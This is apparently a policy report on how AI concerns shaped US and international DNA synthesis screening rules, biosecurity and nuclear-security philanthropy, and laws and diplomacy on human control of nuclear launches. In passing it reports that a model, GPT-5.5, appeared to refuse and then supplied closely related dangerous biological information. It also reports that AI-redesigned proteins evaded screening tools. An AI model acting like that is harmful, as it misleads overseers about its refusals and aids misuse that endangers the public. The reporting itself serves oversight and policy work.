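The open letter from AI executives and scientists followed late on June 3, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which names FAI and the Institute for Progress, another think tank, as the letter's main organisers. GEN's introduction calls screening "both pro-AI and pro-safety", and the signatories listed on FAI's page support that description. They include the heads of the leading AI companies and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, although the law would regulate their companies. So did Richard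 Ebright and Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now, which campaigns against risky pathogen research.

These people could sign the same letter because they did not need to agree about AI. Epstein and colleagues describe three views of screening among specialists. Some consider it largely for show, since universities already supervise their laboratories. Others value it mainly because common standards protect the DNA industry from liability and scandal. A third group fears that AI will help someone engineer a pandemic. Only the third view depends on AI, and the organisers wrote a letter that people who held the second view could also support.

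Individual supporters were free to put AI first. Wormuth, the president of NTI, said the next day that AI and DNA synthesis together could lower the barrier to misuse. Three weeks later Ossoff quoted the letter's warning to OSTP's director. He also went further than the letter by writing that AI can now develop synthetic nucleic acid, when an AI model can only design the sequence.

The signatories had asked Congress to act "this session". By mid-November NTI was urging sponsors to merge S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The AI companies' support had drawn attention and a letter from at least one senator, but Congress had not passed a law. That may be due more to Congress than to the argument, since Mehta and Hopkins point out that Congress has been passing unusually few laws on any subject.

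### The White House policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, 15 months after the deadline in Executive Order 14292. It keeps the 2024 framework's purchasing rule for federally funded researchers. The main change is that suppliers no longer vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will set standards and verify the screening services suppliers use, while HHS and the Department of Agriculture maintain a public list of approved suppliers. Once fully in effect, the policy will also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, which should end the confusion over the rules.

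According to NTI, other terms are stricter than before. A desktop synthesis machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements take effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

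The penalties are the toughest part of the new policy. They match those in Executive Order 14292, so they come from an order about gain-of-function research. The AI Action Plan also called for enforcement, but it came out after the order.

The policy's main weakness is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing this. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, and Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that about 75% of domestic life-science research is federally funded. However, someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant, and could look for a supplier that serves only privately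 funded customers and so has little reason to pay for screening.

Specialists were mostly pleased but had reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, reports their reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also welcomed the policy but criticised its exemption for orders under 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many desktop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins but does not require it. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

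Endy doubted that NIST would have the money for its new duties in time, and the policy makes those duties subject to available funding. If there are too few verifiers, suppliers could be left waiting for approval, or the government could return to self-declaration.

News coverage also readily links the subject to AI. 王 introduced NSTM-6 as arriving amid growing worry that AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to create. A reader would not guess from this that the legal basis for NSTM-6 was an order about laboratory research.

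### Counting federal actions

Mehta and Hopkins counted a jump in federal actions from 2022 onwards. The dates and titles of the 18 recent actions complicate the inference that AI caused the jump.

| Period | Federal actions | AI in the title |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to August 2023, before order 14110 | 6 | 1 |
| October 2023 to August 2024, with order 14110 in force | 8 | 3 |
| April 2025 to January 2026, after its withdrawal | 4 | 0 |

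A third of the actions came before Biden's AI order. The two from 2022 without an AI label were an order on the bioeconomy and the National Biodefense Strategy. The bioeconomy order mentions AI as a tool for using biological data, not as a danger. But Representative Anna Eshoo made the AI argument in a letter in October 2022, before it was common.

The pace was fastest while order 14110 was in force. The titles here understate AI's influence, most clearly the title of the 2024 framework. In February 2024, NIST announced a screening partnership to develop safety tools against "potential misuse of AI". But the description on its programme page *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, also among the 18, refers to accidental or deliberate misuse and does not mention AI. NIST last revised that page in August 2026, so the wording may have changed with the administration.

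Titles can also exaggerate the connection between DNA screening and AI. Executive Order 14110 and Homeland Security's March 2024 AI roadmap covered AI broadly, and DNA screening was a small part of each.

After Biden's AI order was revoked, federal activity on screening continued, but AI no longer appeared in the titles of the actions. The last four are a report by a national commission on biotechnology, two bills and executive order 14292. Four actions are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that interest in screening collapsed when the AI order was revoked.

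The count also gives a letter from one member of Congress the same weight as a presidential order. The list leaves out the HHS guidance of October 2023, which supplied most of the technical substance, and it stops in February 2026, before the open letter and NSTM-6. The count is better evidence that activity on screening increased than of why it increased.

### Other causes

COVID-19 and the argument over its origins are the most obvious alternative. In May 2024, about a week after releasing the screening framework under an AI order, OSTP issued new rules on risky pathogen research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024) reported that the pandemic and concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan had spurred those rules. Trump's order 14292 then set out to replace both the framework and the rules.

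Concern about laboratories remained strong without AI. In July 2026, the White House released another policy on high-risk research. Nextgov mentioned AI in its headline, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, explained the policy with three principles that don't mention AI: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole research system must monitor risks, and those who run or fund studies must answer for them.

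The pandemic is not the full explanation, however. It may have helped to revive the HHS review in August 2020, but the review led only to voluntary guidance for the next three years, and the federal funding condition came with the AI order.

Screening met little resistance partly because the industry supported it. As DNA became cheaper, paying experts to investigate flagged orders became a larger share of its cost. Companies that screened were at a disadvantage against those that did not, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that large suppliers could also benefit because smaller rivals would find compliance harder. But the industry had been organising around screening since 2006, so its support cannot explain why the government acted in 2023.

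Rivalry with China fits the timing of federal action better. According to Mehta and Hopkins, American intelligence agencies have consistently listed biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in their public assessments since 2022, the year the number of federal actions began to rise. They also describe an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, whose discovery prompted calls for tighter controls. Concern about China gives Republicans such as Cotton a reason unrelated to Biden's AI policy to support screening.

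Foreign governments have proposed mandatory screening in laws about biotechnology rather than AI, which allows a partial comparison. The European Commission's proposal, made in December 2025, includes fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. If it passes, the European Union will have a broader rule than NSTM-6. New Zealand's government included mandatory screening in a bill on gene technology, which stalled over provisions on genetically modified organisms. Attaching screening to a larger subject, whether or not that subject is AI, can expose it to that subject's disputes.

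### How much credit AI deserves

Whether the president or Congress acts on screening has mattered at least as much as whether the measure is presented as AI policy. In July 2023, members of Congress introduced two gene synthesis bills without AI in their titles, and neither became law. Biden's AI order succeeded, but a president can set conditions on grants without a vote in Congress. Trump later did much the same through an order that was not about AI. Congress has still not passed S. 3741, which has an AI rationale and the backing of AI executives.

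AI still seems to have affected the timing. Advisers had recommended a funding condition in 2006 and researchers had revived the idea in 2015, but no president had adopted it. Biden wanted measures against the dangers of AI, and screening was a detailed proposal that agencies could carry out quickly, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Without the AI order, HHS would still have published its guidance in October 2023. The guidance probably would have stayed voluntary for longer, although the California law and the 2023 bills suggest that pressure for firmer rules was building.

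AI has also changed part of the technical problem. In October 2025, scientists from Microsoft, DNA companies and other organisations showed that AI could help redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed their sequences. They then helped develop a software patch that caught all but 3% of such orders. But screening had weaknesses that did not depend on AI. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt found that 36 of 38 companies would supply DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT.

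The AI order turned screening advice into a condition of funding, and its withdrawal left that condition vulnerable before anyone had enforced it. Screening then depended on an order about laboratory safety, which kept the requirement in place under a new president and added the penalties it had lacked. Supporters of other AI-framed proposals may not have a second justification that matters as much to the next administration. Even NSTM-6 is an executive policy, so a later president with little interest in either AI or gain-of-function research could revise it without Congress.

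## Who pays for AI-framed biosecurity and nuclear work

Groups that campaign for DNA screening or safer nuclear launch procedures depend largely on grants, so donors can influence which subjects they take up and how they describe them. As interest in AI grew, nuclear groups needed new donors more urgently than biosecurity groups did, because one of their largest donors was already leaving.

### MacArthur's exit

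In June 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation, announced that it would stop funding nuclear work after a final three-year, $30 million programme. In 2022 Longview, a philanthropic adviser focused on catastrophic risks, cited two estimates of what the field stood to lose. The Peace and Security Funding Index, which tracks grants, put MacArthur's share at 54% of $51.9 million in nuclear security grants in 2018. The evaluation firm ORS Impact put it at 45% of an $81 million field.

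MacArthur gave about $28 million according to the index and about $36 million according to ORS Impact, so the two sources disagree about MacArthur's own giving as well as the size of the field. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives a much lower figure for MacArthur, an average of about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, when the field received roughly $47 million a year. Toma used data from the funders' network behind the index, so the difference from the index is probably due to timing, since a foundation that awards several years' money at once has an unusually high total in the year of the award. ORS Impact may have counted a wider range of work. MacArthur may well have supplied half of the field's money in a big year, but its average was closer to a third.

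Toma's total of $47 million appears to be the latest published figure. Toma expected it to fall by only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. The type of funding was a bigger worry than the amount. MacArthur made large, flexible, multi-year grants, and some of the groups it supported had few other major funders. A group that replaces such a grant with money for a specific project may keep its staff but lose the freedom to choose its subjects.

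Longview Philanthropy gave MacArthur's departure from the field, rather than AI, as its reason for looking at nuclear work. Its first nuclear grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, mainly for policies to stop a conflict escalating into nuclear war. Today its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund gives "particular focus" to the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons, within a programme that also covers arms control and relations between the major powers.

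### Grants that specified the subject

After MacArthur left the field, the Carnegie Corporation of New York was the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. In January 2025 it invited proposals on how new technology affects nuclear risk, especially in space, AI, cyberspace and quantum science. Applicants therefore had to write about technology, though not necessarily about AI. Carnegie's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) names the seven winners.

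Only one of the seven project descriptions mentions AI. For that project, the Arms Control Association received $500,000 to write safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations, with the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment as partners. Two other projects concern space. The remaining four refer to "emerging and disruptive technologies," which may include AI. One of these four grants went to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and a British partner. *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025) describes a study of whether new technology could track mobile missile launchers and sea-based weapons. Strategists have worried about such tracking since the Cold War, because a state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early.

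In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security, according to *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (FAS, 2024). FAS has worked on nuclear weapons since scientists founded it in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. The grant paid for the expert roundtables on biology and nuclear weapons, but it also took FAS into broader AI policy. The project ended in May 2026 with a report and a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where FAS planned to honour Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. FAS (2026) cited their work on AI regulation, including copyright and child protection, but did not credit them with any nuclear or biosecurity bills.

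A donor can fund AI work without changing the recipient's interests. In *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, announced a project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems but didn't give the size of the grant. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, said IST had studied AI's effects on national security since 2017, so Longview seems to have funded work that IST already wanted to do.

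### What nuclear donors chose when AI was optional

A competition in which applicants could ignore AI is a better test of donors' preferences. In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens launched what became the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the consortium was particularly interested in how nuclear weapons intersect with space and AI. But Carnegie's *Call for Proposals* (2025) listed AI only as an example of emerging technology, which was one of five eligible subjects. The others were arms control, open-source intelligence, training and crisis management.

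Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 winners from nearly 500 applications. They shared $5.44 million. None of the project titles mentions AI. Three of the projects concern nuclear weapons or escalation in space, and together they received $1.36 million.

On the same day, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations. Eight of the grants were its contributions to consortium projects, and it chose the other 12 on its own. The table below sorts the grants from all three rounds by their titles and stated purposes, and counts the shared projects once.

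| Grant round | Grants | About AI | Uses AI as a tool | Emerging technology in general | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's technology call, 2025 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consortium's first round, 2026 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Carnegie's own selections, January 2026 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The two grants about AI come to $900,000 of the $13.9 million awarded, or about 6%. Even if all five general technology projects were mainly about AI, the share would be under a quarter. The project that uses AI as a tool is run by Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, which received $450,000 to simulate how a crisis escalates and test ways of calming it. This is nuclear work done with AI, and funders can support it without believing that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

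AI is more prominent in Carnegie Corporation of New York's publicity for its nuclear grants than in the grants themselves. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) opens by promising research on how "artificial intelligence and space are shaping nuclear risks". Only one of the 20 grants it lists is about AI. That grant gives IST $400,000 to run a programme that teaches nuclear and AI specialists about each other's fields. Carnegie's other grants mostly fund traditional work, such as unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, fellowships and training for journalists.

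The list of winners cannot show whether reviewers were unimpressed by AI proposals or received few of them. Comparing the success rates of AI and other proposals would be more informative, and the consortium has published data on who applied and what they proposed. Longview says the first round drew over $68 million in promising proposals, so the consortium could fund only about 8% of them by value. Competition this intense gives applicants a strong reason to mention whatever they think donors want to hear.

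The consortium's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) gave AI less prominence. It dropped the separate category for technology and listed AI with space and cyber as areas a nuclear crisis could spread into. The consortium also told applicants to explain why their topic mattered and show enough expertise to cover it credibly, which should discourage superficial references to AI. It expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter 2026, and no awards had appeared by early December.

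Grants for AI and nuclear work have not replaced the funding that MacArthur withdrew. Those with published amounts total about $2.4 million since 2024, even counting all of the Future of Life Institute's grant as nuclear, while MacArthur gave an average of $15 million a year. The total excludes Longview's grant to IST, whose amount is unpublished, but that grant would have to be very large to change the comparison.

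### Biosecurity donors and their budgets

Biosecurity has attracted far more money than nuclear work during the AI boom, mostly from different donors. Its largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient had made more than 140 biosecurity grants, worth over $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the funder's biosecurity page.

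In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), the biosecurity team said it expected to direct more than $100 million that year. AIxBio is a priority within one of the call's four categories but has no separate budget. The team wanted AI model tests credible enough to force a response if a model fails, and safeguards that can withstand determined misuse. The other categories include respirators, air cleaning, public policy and recruitment. Much of this work would help against any airborne pandemic.

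The call lists DNA screening twice, under technical safeguards as an example of work involving both AI and biology, and under policy as a subject for ordinary legislative advocacy, with no mention of AI. A screening group could therefore apply under either heading. At least for this donor, a good screening proposal may not need the AI label to get funded.

AI has affected the size of the biosecurity budget more clearly than how it is divided. cwbakerlee (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* that progress in AI and biotechnology had made the team want to "spend more and spend faster". AI was only part of the reason, because the biotechnology worries include mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. But donors alarmed by AI may still pay for air filters, and the organisation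 making them doesn't have to call itself an AI group.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is a newer source of funding. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers biosecurity, cyber security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba did not break the total down by area. The foundation also spends heavily on medical research. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets alone.

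One of its biosecurity grants shows what "AI resilience" can include. SecureBio, a non-profit, reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to look for outbreaks, including those caused by pathogens that nobody has listed as a threat. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says that the foundation gave it $17.2 million to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. The grant will also extend nasal swab collection to three more cities. SecureBio expects most of the speedup to come from better logistics, laboratory automation and data processing.

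This work is old, but AI may have made it more important. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grant list includes $570,000 for SecureBio's early warning project, under a title that does not mention AI. The system would detect a natural outbreak as well as an engineered one. But SecureBio's argument for urgency relies on AI. SecureBio reports that the leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own speciality, and expects that engineered pathogens could become easier to make.

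AI companies also give money directly, in several forms that a headline figure can obscure:

- **Investments.** The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio and had earlier backed Valthos, another biosecurity company. An investor receives a stake in return, and a non-profit cannot apply for this kind of money.
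- **Pooled grants.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropists in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at over $10 million, for AI safety research in general.
- **Small policy grants.** OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in cash for 14 projects, or about $71,000 each on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

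Three of those 14 projects went to organisations known for nuclear or biological work. NTI's biosecurity programme will study how to share information about AIxBio risks across borders. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reported that NTI's share was unclear. The Council on Strategic Risks will train national security professionals in AI safety. IST will develop ways to detect and respond to AI systems that improve themselves without control. The IST and Council projects are new work on AI, and neither summary mentions nuclear weapons or biology.

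### The British AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest single commitment came from Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertised up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

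Up to two-thirds of the headline total is therefore not cash. Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs to run large models, but it cannot use them to pay biologists or buy equipment. They also cost the companies less than their face value if the companies sell access to their models at a profit, and they encourage the laboratory to build its work around its donors' products. The government did not name a director, site or start date, or say over how many years it would spend its own £100 million.

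British biosecurity funding without the AI label varies widely. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* announced a general biosecurity competition in 2026 with up to £2 million available. A year earlier, the government had promised a billion pounds for a new national biosecurity centre, mainly to replace ageing animal health laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey. The announcement, *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025), linked the growing danger of animal disease to climate change. A permanent laboratory complex, a research competition and an AI institute have such different costs that comparing their budgets reveals little about the value of the AI label, but the Weybridge funding shows that a British minister could win a very large biosecurity budget without it.

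### Additional money and redirected money

A grant with an AI label adds money to a field only if the donor would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. If the donor would have funded the same field anyway, the label only changes which projects receive support. Donors rarely say what they would have done, but their earlier giving is some evidence.

The OpenAI Foundation's money probably adds to what biosecurity would otherwise have received. The foundation's wealth comes from an AI company, and it entered biosecurity as part of a programme about AI. Its grant to SecureBio also came as funding from Coefficient Giving was becoming less certain. SecureBio credits Coefficient Giving with helping it expand wastewater sequencing, but in its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving placed this kind of detection outside its team's core priorities and warned that such proposals were much less likely to succeed.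 Without a donor interested in AI resilience, SecureBio might have struggled to find $17.2 million for faster detection.

Coefficient Giving's explanation also suggests that the money is new. The $100 million expected in one year is large compared with the roughly $260 million it had given in all previous years combined, though that figure for the year is only a forecast. The team also cites threats other than AI, so not all of the increase can be attributed to AI.

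British support is also likely to be partly additional. Stan describes the lab as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security. The money seems to have come from a political decision about AI, and a health or defence minister might not have obtained it for the same purpose. The lab will start by looking for new biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, both of which governments wanted long before they worried about AI.

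The nuclear money looks more like existing funding that was redirected. Carnegie had funded nuclear security for four decades before its technology call, and the $3.2 million may have come from a budget that would have gone to nuclear groups anyway. A specialist in talks with Russia would have struggled to win one of the technology grants. But three months after announcing them, Carnegie gave the National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for such talks, so there is little sign that technology had displaced its traditional work.

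The Future of Life Institute's grants show more sign of a shift towards AI. Its *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced at least $3 million for research on the consequences of nuclear war, with no requirement to study AI. Two years later, the institute's $1.5 million for FAS covered nuclear weapons only as part of a project on AI. Two programmes are not enough to establish a trend, particularly for an organisation that has campaigned on AI since its early years. But they show how a donor can keep supporting nuclear experts while changing what it pays them to study, which affects the field's research priorities.

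### Depending on donors with a stake in AI

Nuclear groups already know the danger of relying on one donor, because MacArthur left for reasons unrelated to any one grantee's performance. Biosecurity groups that turn to AI money also face another problem, because some of their new donors sell the technology whose risks the groups study.

SecureBio faces this conflict because it has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation and tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. The foundation is legally separate from the company, but its endowment is its stake in OpenAI and the two boards are almost identical. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for outbreak detection and doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish. The detection and testing teams have separate leaders and budgets.

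There is some evidence that this separation works. In spring 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio's AI team published serious concerns about GPT-5.5, including cases where the model appeared to refuse but then supplied closely related dangerous information. This is only one critical report, though, and SecureBio could still soften its wording in future ones, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. SecureBio also has a closer financial tie than the grant. AI companies usually pay it for the evaluations, so the team that judges a model already depends on fees from its developer.

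A donor can also influence a field without interfering with any grantee. AI companies have an interest in defences that let them keep releasing more capable models, such as disease surveillance, better masks and DNA screening. A legal limit on what a model may do, however, would cost them money. Biosecurity groups have their own good reasons to want these defences and have worked on them for decades. But if AI companies pay for a growing share of the field, groups that favour restrictions on AI may find it harder to raise money. The companies could also point to their grants when legislators ask what they are doing about biological risk.

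Groups that depend on AI money face a financial risk that is easy to overlook while AI companies are doing well. Zaremba puts the OpenAI Foundation's long-term commitment to AI resilience and medical research at $25 billion combined. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it would have less to give if the company's value fell. Public interest in AI might well decline at the same time, and a group that had tied both its message and its budget to AI would then lose funding and attention together.

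Defenders of these donors reply that many of them supported the work before it had an AI label. This reply is strong for Coefficient Giving, which, as Open Philanthropy, gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017, when few people connected biosecurity with AI. Its grant list also includes $2.3 million to the drug company Exscientia for work on interferon lambda, part of the body's defence against viruses. Longview and the Future of Life Institute have also made nuclear grants that did not depend on AI. A donor that had funded pandemic preparedness for years is unlikely to have invented the AI threat as an excuse to do so.

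The reply does not apply to every donor. The OpenAI Foundation has no comparable record in biosecurity from before the AI boom, although it said in March 2026 that it wanted to prepare for natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. An early start does not remove a conflict of interest that arose later. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and journalists have criticised the influence of his philanthropy on AI policy in Washington. His earlier grants are good evidence that he cares about pandemics, but they do not show that a grantee would feel free to criticise Anthropic.

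Independent money is most valuable for research whose results could hurt an AI company. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, whose fortune comes from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, gave $3.4 million to a team led from the University of Virginia. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), the researchers will recruit about 150 students and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or a web search. A separate company, Signature Science, will try the protocols with harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them. The experiment should measure uplift more directly than a written test of the model can. If the models help a great deal, their developers may face pressure to restrict them. Biosecurity groups may find it harder to raise money by talking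 about AI if the models help very little.

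## What AI framing has won in arms control and diplomacy

Linking nuclear weapons to AI has helped produce a US law, a joint US-China statement and a vote at the United Nations, all about keeping people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None is known to have made a government change how it runs its nuclear forces. Over the same years, proposals that would have forced such changes mostly failed, whether or not their supporters mentioned AI.

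### From an AI commission to American law

AI specialists did more than arms control groups to get human control of nuclear launches into official American policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the United States to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, proposed such a statement that year. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird", and that it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

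Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on President Biden's National Security Council, remembered nuclear specialists asking why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems. People had feared for decades that a machine could start a nuclear war, but the officials who wrote the American promise thought of that promise as AI policy from the start.

Governments have also made the same promise without the AI label. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the three governments did not mention AI and described the pledge as long-standing policy.

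The 2023 U.S. Senate bill would have turned the promise into a limit on spending. It defined meaningful human control as control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of an attack. Two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Ken Buck, introduced the House version. Fox News reported that Senator Markey also offered the ban as an amendment, alongside others that his office said would advance disarmament and move money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

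The sponsors cited a State Department declaration on military AI as a precedent because its first version called for human control of nuclear decisions. The department then removed that passage. According to Shanahan, the final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

Congress acted on AI and nuclear weapons in December 2024, through the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1638, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces, opens with the benefits AI could bring to early warning, planning and the upkeep of warheads. It then sets a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section contains no spending ban, reporting duty or penalty. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered the information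 that leads to a decision as well as carrying the decision out.

The AI connection brought in a new ally, the AI advocacy group Encode, which says it helped to develop the section and led a coalition on it. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the result as the country's first policy on AI in NC3. The Pentagon had already made such a policy in 2022, and Congress added the force of statute. Legislators could support the section without wanting fewer weapons, and in the same act they asked the Pentagon for a path towards a possible expansion of American nuclear forces (Liang, 2025, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*).

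A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons advanced in the Senate in 2026. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans or to kill without human authorisation. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), published by her office, argues that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, however good the machines are. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a launch ban into its draft of the 2027 defence act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would categorically forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but its Republican majority accepted the language. Slotkin had told NOTUS that a provision gets into the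 committee's base text only if both parties agree to it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

The 2023 bill was also presented as AI legislation, so that framing alone cannot explain why the ban did better three years later. Liang attributes the Senate's new interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The nuclear ban then advanced as one clause in a much larger framework for autonomous weapons, helped by a dispute about military AI that its supporters had not started.

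The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's broader proposal, which would have banned AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch. The 2023 bill had also covered target selection. The launch ban itself may not survive. The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its own directive on autonomous weapons and left it more discretion. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

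### The Lima statement and the UN votes

On November 16, 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording, quoted in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), is simpler than the American promise of 2022. It covers the decision but not the warnings and advice behind it. The two governments did not define human control or agree on a way to check it. Vaddi, whose colleagues had worked towards the statement for about two years, would not call it an agreement, but he considered it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting.

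The statement soon lent support to the law. As Congress was finishing the 2025 defence act, Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the act's provision on nuclear decisions as a policy that Biden and Xi had both accepted.

Other governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a broad resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later it passed a resolution specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control over systems that include AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. Both resolutions are recommendations, so even the states that voted for them took on no legal duty.

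The American vote shows that agreement on a principle can settle very little, since the resolution called on nuclear powers to do much the same thing the United States had already promised to do.

### The Rome appeal

In July 2026 Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists met for three days at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo and issued the Rome Declaration. The participants wrote in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The word "reckless" is vague enough that any government can describe its own use of AI as careful.

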